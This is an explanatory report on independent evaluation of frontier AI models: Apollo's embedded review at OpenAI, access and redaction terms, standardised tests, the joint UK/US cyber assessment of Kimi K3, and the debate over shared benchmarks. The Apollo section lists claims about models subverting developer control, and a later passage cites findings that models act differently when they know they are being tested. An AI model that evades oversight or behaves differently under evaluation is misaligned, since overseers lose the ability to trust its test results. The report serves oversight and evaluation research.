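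Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. They will assess four claims:

- that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' control;
- that strong tests don't provoke subversion;
- that models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- that their reasoning would give it away.

OpenAI will give Apollo's team relevant code and training data, and let it query versions of the models saved during training. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

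OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its publications, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The terms on information from staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

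Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and nobody recorded it. Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it, because there would be no record to check. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it gives OpenAI the most control over things that only its employees know. An employee who wants to report a problem may also hesitate if the company will hear about the conversation first.

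### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitment under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that six companies signed in September. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, finds that plausible and calls the four assessors credible and their work valuable. But he complains that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised more on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access.

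Both readings can be right. The accord doesn't say how companies should conduct independent reviews, so a narrow programme can satisfy it. "Employee-like access" is a more demanding standard, and OpenAI's terms don't meet it, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval for each colleague they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

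OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The first phase may be a step towards full access, but that would be easier to believe if OpenAI published a date and a list of what it will open up next.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI, however, presents the programme as the start of a deeper arrangement. Boise State Public Radio doesn't report why OpenAI dismissed the three, so the dismissals are weak evidence of its intentions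 for the programme, and the published terms are better evidence.

### Embedded review and standardised tests

An embedded team fits its work to one company's models, records and staff. It can follow up an unexpected clue, such as a warning in a training log, by asking the engineer who wrote it. But a team at another company will ask different questions under a different contract, so readers can't use the two teams' reports to rank the companies. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

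A standardised test like the Virology Capabilities Test can cover models from many companies, but it reveals little about how a developer trained a model or how staff use it.

Embedded evaluators can check for several problems that undermine benchmark scores. If they can search the training data, they can look for test items directly instead of inferring contamination from a model's answers. With access to internal results, they could count how many variants and settings the developer tried before publishing the best score. They could also compare a model's behaviour on a test with its behaviour in internal use, which matters because research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may act differently when they know they are being tested. Evaluators who want to do any of this should ask for it in the contract, because a review limited to other claims may not include the necessary records.

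Once a model is public, outsiders can check an embedded team's review by running the same standardised test and comparing their score with the one the team reported. A large gap would suggest that the two groups tested different versions of the model or used different safeguards or levels of elicitation. Comparisons across companies can also expose inconsistent judgements. If one team calls a model's hacking skills unremarkable and another calls a lower-scoring model dangerous, at least one of those judgements needs explaining.

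METR has tried an approach between the two. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and a wide range of nonpublic information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This gives readers a more consistent picture than separate reviews by different evaluators. However, METR could disclose only the nonpublic information that the companies approved, so differences in the public evidence could reflect what each company allowed.

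With little extra effort, every embedded team could run a small common set of capability tests with the safeguards off, in addition to its own investigation. The scores would make separate reviews easier to compare without limiting what each team can look for.

### What small teams can do without special access

Many grant-funded teams will never work inside a frontier developer, and the AI Safety Fund's rule on deployed models often limited its grantees to released systems anyway. These teams can still do much of the work that standardised evaluation needs, including writing test items, measuring human performance on them, rerunning a common test on every new model, auditing other people's benchmarks and carrying out uplift studies. One programmer working alone found faults in SWE-bench Pro without help from any AI developer.

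A small team can also build a test for others to run. SecureBio's virology questions reached unreleased models because developers adopted the test or gave SecureBio access. The team has to make such a test easy to run inside a company.

Researchers can also test models with public weights. A team that downloads a model can remove its refusals, train it further and repeat the test as often as it can afford, without asking permission. This helps researchers develop elicitation methods and estimate how much ability safeguards usually hide, though the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

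Testing through a public interface can break a company's terms of use. In 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter saying that evaluators feared account bans or legal action if they tested models without approval (ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*). They asked for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith research. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a university workshop that October supported similar protections. A team that uses dangerous prompts should get the developer's written permission before starting, because a ban halfway through a study could ruin it.

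### Terms to settle before the work starts

More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September 2026 that sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's proposal of 14 October adds private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Together with the cases above, these suggest what an evaluator should put in writing:

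- **Scope and time.** The agreement should name the questions, the model versions and a minimum number of working days. The clock should start when the evaluator has received all the agreed data, and late data should extend the deadline.
- **Access.** It should say whether safeguards will be off, whether the evaluator can see the model's reasoning, and how much computing it will get. The evaluator should be free to report any request that the developer refused.
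- **Staff.** Evaluators should be able to choose whom they interview and speak to them without a manager present. If the developer has to confirm what employees say, it should have a deadline.
- **Publication.** The developer can comment and correct errors, but the evaluator should decide on the final text. If the developer hasn't answered by a fixed date, the evaluator can publish.
- **Redaction.** A closed list should define what the developer can remove. Someone whom both sides trust should settle disputes, since a developer that interprets its own categories can stretch them.
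- **Security and conflicts.** Both sides should agree on how the evaluator will protect secrets, which other companies it may work for, and what financial ties it has to the developer.
- **Early termination.** If the developer ends the work, the evaluator should keep the right to publish what it has found so far and to say who stopped the review.

The evaluator should also agree on how to describe redactions. METR's report on GPT-5 is a good example. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about that, but they know what kind of evidence is missing.

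For standardised tests, the contract should protect the right to publish the settings and results that others need to compare or repeat the work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, recommends as much transparency as possible by default and enough detail for replication where feasible. If a developer can redact the harness, the number of attempts or the refusal rate, it can make an accurate score useless for comparison.

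Funders should ask to see the access agreement before they release money for work that depends on it. They should also pay for a fallback, such as the same test on released models, so that a developer can't end the project by withdrawing access. A grant should never require a good relationship with the developer or penalise the evaluator for refusing bad terms.

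## Turning a funded evaluation into a shared standard

A team can have sound tasks, enough money and a fair access agreement, and still be the only one using its test. To become a shared standard, the test has to spread to other evaluators, then to developers and government institutes, and perhaps into official guidance or law.

### From one team's test to common use

The team first has to release the test, or at least a way to run it. Safety concerns can delay this. Nemesys Insights' bacterial benchmark was still awaiting publication six months after the Frontier Model Forum called it complete. Sometimes outsiders can't get the code to work, and the team can avoid this by writing the test for common evaluation software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects most evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks, and notes that programs such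 as Inspect and Moonshot come with many of them installed.

Another team then has to repeat the test and get about the same result. This costs nearly as much as the first run and usually brings less credit, so it rarely happens unless someone organises it. Institutes in the network jointly ran safety tests on AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led those on cybersecurity. According to UK AISI, the grades that models gave the agents' runs frequently differed from those of human graders, and models can't yet reliably replace human graders. Two teams using different grading models could therefore score the same behaviour differently.

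Next, developers and institutes have to adopt the test. A developer gains little from a test that makes it look worse than its competitors, and an official has no use for a score that doesn't affect a decision. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle at the start which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. Buyers can also create demand. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs benchmarks, plans to turn the results of its AILuminate safety benchmark into a risk label for purchasing and company management. It also plans versions for different regions, languages and industries, so labels from two countries may not mean the same thing.

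Official guidance usually covers methods and leaves out individual tests. NIST has outlined a general standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but doesn't intend to prescribe specific methods because they are changing too fast. After writing a first draft, NIST will have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor to a national delegation at ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies.

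Industry is also trying to shape the text of the standard. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asks for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and offers its own technical reports as a source. In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use them "where appropriate". If that wording reached the standard, developers would still decide when to allow outside assessments.

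Guidance can become compulsory without a new law. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls that federal contractors must now implement. A purchasing rule could also make NIST's guide to benchmark evaluations compulsory. Requiring a particular benchmark would be riskier. An agency that had written SWE-bench Verified into its contracts in 2025 would have had to revise them in 2026, when OpenAI found that many of the tasks were broken.

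### What the government institutes have agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which the network's members agreed when they met in San Diego in 2025. Among other things, evaluators should state their objective in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, check quality even when money is short, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

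The members didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be. If evaluators can leave out the refusal rate or the number of attempts, two reports that follow the same template may still not be comparable.

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which it wrote for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Much of the advice concerns elicitation. The International Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to adjust prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

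- two to five items for early experiments;
- 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score.

The split works for a benchmark with thousands of questions but not for a small one. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, has 41 tasks, so the final part would contain between 8 and 12. If a model solved 5 of 10 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 19% to 81%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. For small tests, evaluators should tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for scoring.

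Separate splits also make results harder to compare. If two institutes each choose their own 25% of a benchmark, they report scores on different questions. The builder should choose one split and publish it with the test, or keep the questions used for scoring secret.

The network also advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, number each version of the test and keep complete logs. They should record which company hosted the model, because hosts may run the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. An unexpectedly low score can come from a faulty setup, so evaluators should compare early results with published ones. They should also report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested.

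The network warns that automatic grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

The document doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, agents and propensity, expert assessments, and uplift studies. An evaluator could follow all of its advice and still not know whether DualChem's top score of 67% is cause for concern. Leaving out agents is the most serious gap, because many of the tests that now inform safety decisions involve long tasks with tools. The network refers readers to NIST and METR for those tests, and UK AISI says the network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next best practices.

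### The joint test of Kimi K3

The UK and US institutes tried a shared approach on a real model in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on the model's hacking abilities on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Reporting before the weights were due was useful because a developer can't take back published weights. The institutes could hardly have built and checked a new test in the week after the model's release.

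They used two existing tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens.

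| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 had been the most cyber-capable model with public weights as of June. The institutes turned off system-level safeguards for the closed US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

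The finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders is solid. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 7% at 95% confidence. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. It scored 32% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24%, a gap equal to the credit for about three tasks, although it also did better on the network test.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can carry out the attack, but the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. NIST points out that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the target.

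The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines several benchmarks, on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model with an even chance at a task would succeed about 91% of the time if it gained 400 points. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, so its position on the scale is based on ExploitBench alone. The other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

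Two governments quickly agreed on tests and settings in the exercise, but their institutes published one joint set of results, so it doesn't establish whether two laboratories working separately would get the same score. In a stronger trial, each institute would test the same model without seeing the other's scores.

ExploitBench has spread from a university to governments and OpenAI, but it may not be useful for much longer. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI may have used a different harness or scoring rule, but a test can't show whether a new model is better than one that already has a perfect score.

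### New guidance on uplift and independence

The US institute, now called CAISSI, has begun work on a subject the network left out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, is a first draft open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order told US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

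Common methods matter even more for uplift studies than for sets of questions. An evaluator can give the same questions to every new model, but people who have done a laboratory task once are no longer novices. Each study therefore needs new participants, and a difference between two results may come from the participants rather than the models. A useful standard would fix the participants' background, the time limit and the help available to the comparison group.

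The standard should also require absolute results alongside ratios. Zhang and colleagues found that language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. That ratio could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, and the second would worry a biosecurity official far more.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, writes standards for evaluators' working conditions. Transluce's *Governance* says the nonprofit founded and chairs the forum. The forum released its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. The standard led SecureBio to disclose how little time it had with Astra. That disclosure is a modest success, although the standard couldn't get SecureBio more time.

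The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that frontier companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. It also says companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic probably don't meet the condition on other business, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies.

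Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members are themselves too close to the industry. Their donors and staff overlap, and some staff used to work at AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules don't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

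The forum could close these gaps with a longer list of disclosures and a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have tested. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, which no checklist can prevent while developers control access. Strict rules would also shrink an already small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant quoted by NPR, says people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies in their careers.

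### What the rules require

| Rule | Type | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Code that developers choose to sign | Valid, reproducible evaluations, and independent assessment in some situations |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Annual audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State legislation | A system of private bodies that verify AI safety |
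| California AB 1405 | State legislation | Enrolment and rules of conduct for AI auditors |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Monitoring of capabilities, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

None of these appears to name a specific test. The EU code comes closest to regulating how evaluators measure capabilities. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the result). A developer could still meet all three requirements with a benchmark that no competitor uses.

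Koivula and Tlaie say the code requires independent assessment in some situations, and NPR reports that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. Both can be right because the code applies only to developers who sign it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on who should count as qualified and independent.

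An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without testing the model, so an audit doesn't necessarily include a capability evaluation. The Illinois audits will make developers accountable to an outside party, but they will produce comparable scores only if officials or auditors agree on common measurements.

The US government may already have a stricter rule. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a mostly secret federal framework for deciding which frontier models developers can release. After a records request and a lawsuit, the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages, but Marcus says they reveal very little. If the framework names tests, independent researchers can't repeat or improve them.

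A law is unlikely to require a team's new evaluation. The evaluation is more likely to be adopted if the team makes it easy to use under these general rules, by providing stable versions, full settings and evidence that the score is meaningful outside the test.

### The case for common tests now

Safety thresholds are the strongest reason to standardise now. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If two developers use different tests for the same danger, the more cautious one may delay a model while its competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

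OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

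Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to saturate, but it isn't automatically comparable across models, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are whole words and another's are half-words, and both predict a word equally well, the first might have a perplexity of 64 and the second 8, because 8 × 8 = 64. Evaluators could fix this by measuring per character, but they would also need secret text that no model had been trained on. Even then, good general prediction doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so the tests of specific dangers would still be necessary.

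Shared tests also avoid duplicated work. At the AI Safety Fund's average second-round grant of about $473,000, five separate virology tests would cost about $2.4 million and produce five scores that nobody could compare. But some duplication is useful, because a fault in the only test would affect everyone who relies on it. Developers relied on SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half before OpenAI's audit showed how many of its tasks were broken. The money saved by sharing a test should therefore pay for people to check it.

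A fixed set of tests would leave developers less room to choose flattering ones. Freedom to Tinker quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, as saying that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The evidence supports her. Meta tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and OpenAI reported Astra's best OSWorld 2.0 result from any reasoning setting. But these were public benchmarks that many companies used, so agreeing on the test doesn't help much unless developers also agree on the settings and on how many attempts they can make before reporting a score.

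### The case for waiting or keeping a variety of tests

The science may be too immature for a standard, and if officials write a poor test into a rule, it may stay there for years. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people still can't evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few existing resources for evaluating AI are ready to use from start to finish or come with evidence that they work in practice.

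Waiting for the science to mature also has a drawback, because developers already use today's tests to decide on releases and safeguards, and without a common test they will use whichever ones they prefer. The science's immaturity is a good reason not to put a benchmark in a law, but a weaker reason not to adopt a shared test that its owners can correct or retire.

Training to the test is a more serious danger, and it can happen without cheating. If a developer's staff know that one benchmark decides whether a model needs expensive safeguards, they will pay close attention to the score, and they may want a low one if the benchmark measures a dangerous capability. Keeping the questions secret offers some protection, but the public then can't check them, so a shared test needs outside reviewers who will keep them confidential.

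A common list can also draw attention away from risks that nobody has learned to measure. This has already happened to some extent, as NIST's first sequestered tests cover subjects that computers can grade easily and include nothing on cyberattacks or weapons. A team that gets four days with a model may have time only for the required tests, even if the tests are meant as a minimum and the team is free to look for other problems. Any common list should therefore be small enough to leave most of the time for other work.

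Finally, a test of a dangerous skill gives developers a target for improving that skill. A benchmark that breaks hacking into stages and grades each one automatically can also be used to train models. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is consistent with such training but doesn't prove it, because the model also improved greatly in mathematics and other fields. Hiding the questions also helps here. Builders of the most sensitive tests should consider withholding the automatic grader too, since a developer would need it to train a model on similar tasks.

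On balance, the evidence supports shared tests for the few capabilities that already trigger safeguards, such as hacking and biology. Each test should have an owner, a budget for corrections and a date for deciding whether to replace it. The case for using a variety of tests is stronger for new subjects such as deception, where nobody yet knows which method works.

### Shared procedures with different tests

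For the most part, NIST and the network want evaluators to follow common procedures and report the same details, but leave them free to choose their tests. AEF-1 takes a similar approach to evaluators' working conditions. Such rules go out of date slowly, because evaluators will still need to report the number of attempts long after the current benchmarks have saturated.

Supporters of frontier AI auditing also want to make the depth of reviews comparable. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, from a short audit of a system (AAL-1) to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception (AAL-4). They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because some of it is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. The levels would indicate how much to trust a review, but two models reviewed at the same level could have very different abilities.

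Common procedures make a single result easier to trust, but they have the same limit. Comparing models still requires some shared content, as the OSWorld 2.0 scores showed.

Evaluators can supply that content without giving every model the same test. They can run a few reference models on every new test and use the results to link the tests' scales, much as Epoch does for its index. This works only if the tests measure the same ability. Several reference models give a more reliable link than one, and models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2, are suitable because no developer can withdraw them.

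Linking doesn't cost much compared with building a test. Running three reference models on FrontierMath Erdős would cost at most $61,200 at the official spending limit, although that benchmark is so hard that all three might score zero. A funder could pay for these runs in every grant, and an institute could store the models and their settings.

Institutes should also check whether the standards help. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) sketches a way to do this for AI standards in general. Such standards often lack clear measures of success, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. For capability evaluations, one direct measure is to have two teams test the same model under the same guidance, without seeing each other's results, before and after a change to the guidance. If their scores don't move closer together,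 the change hasn't made the evaluations more comparable.
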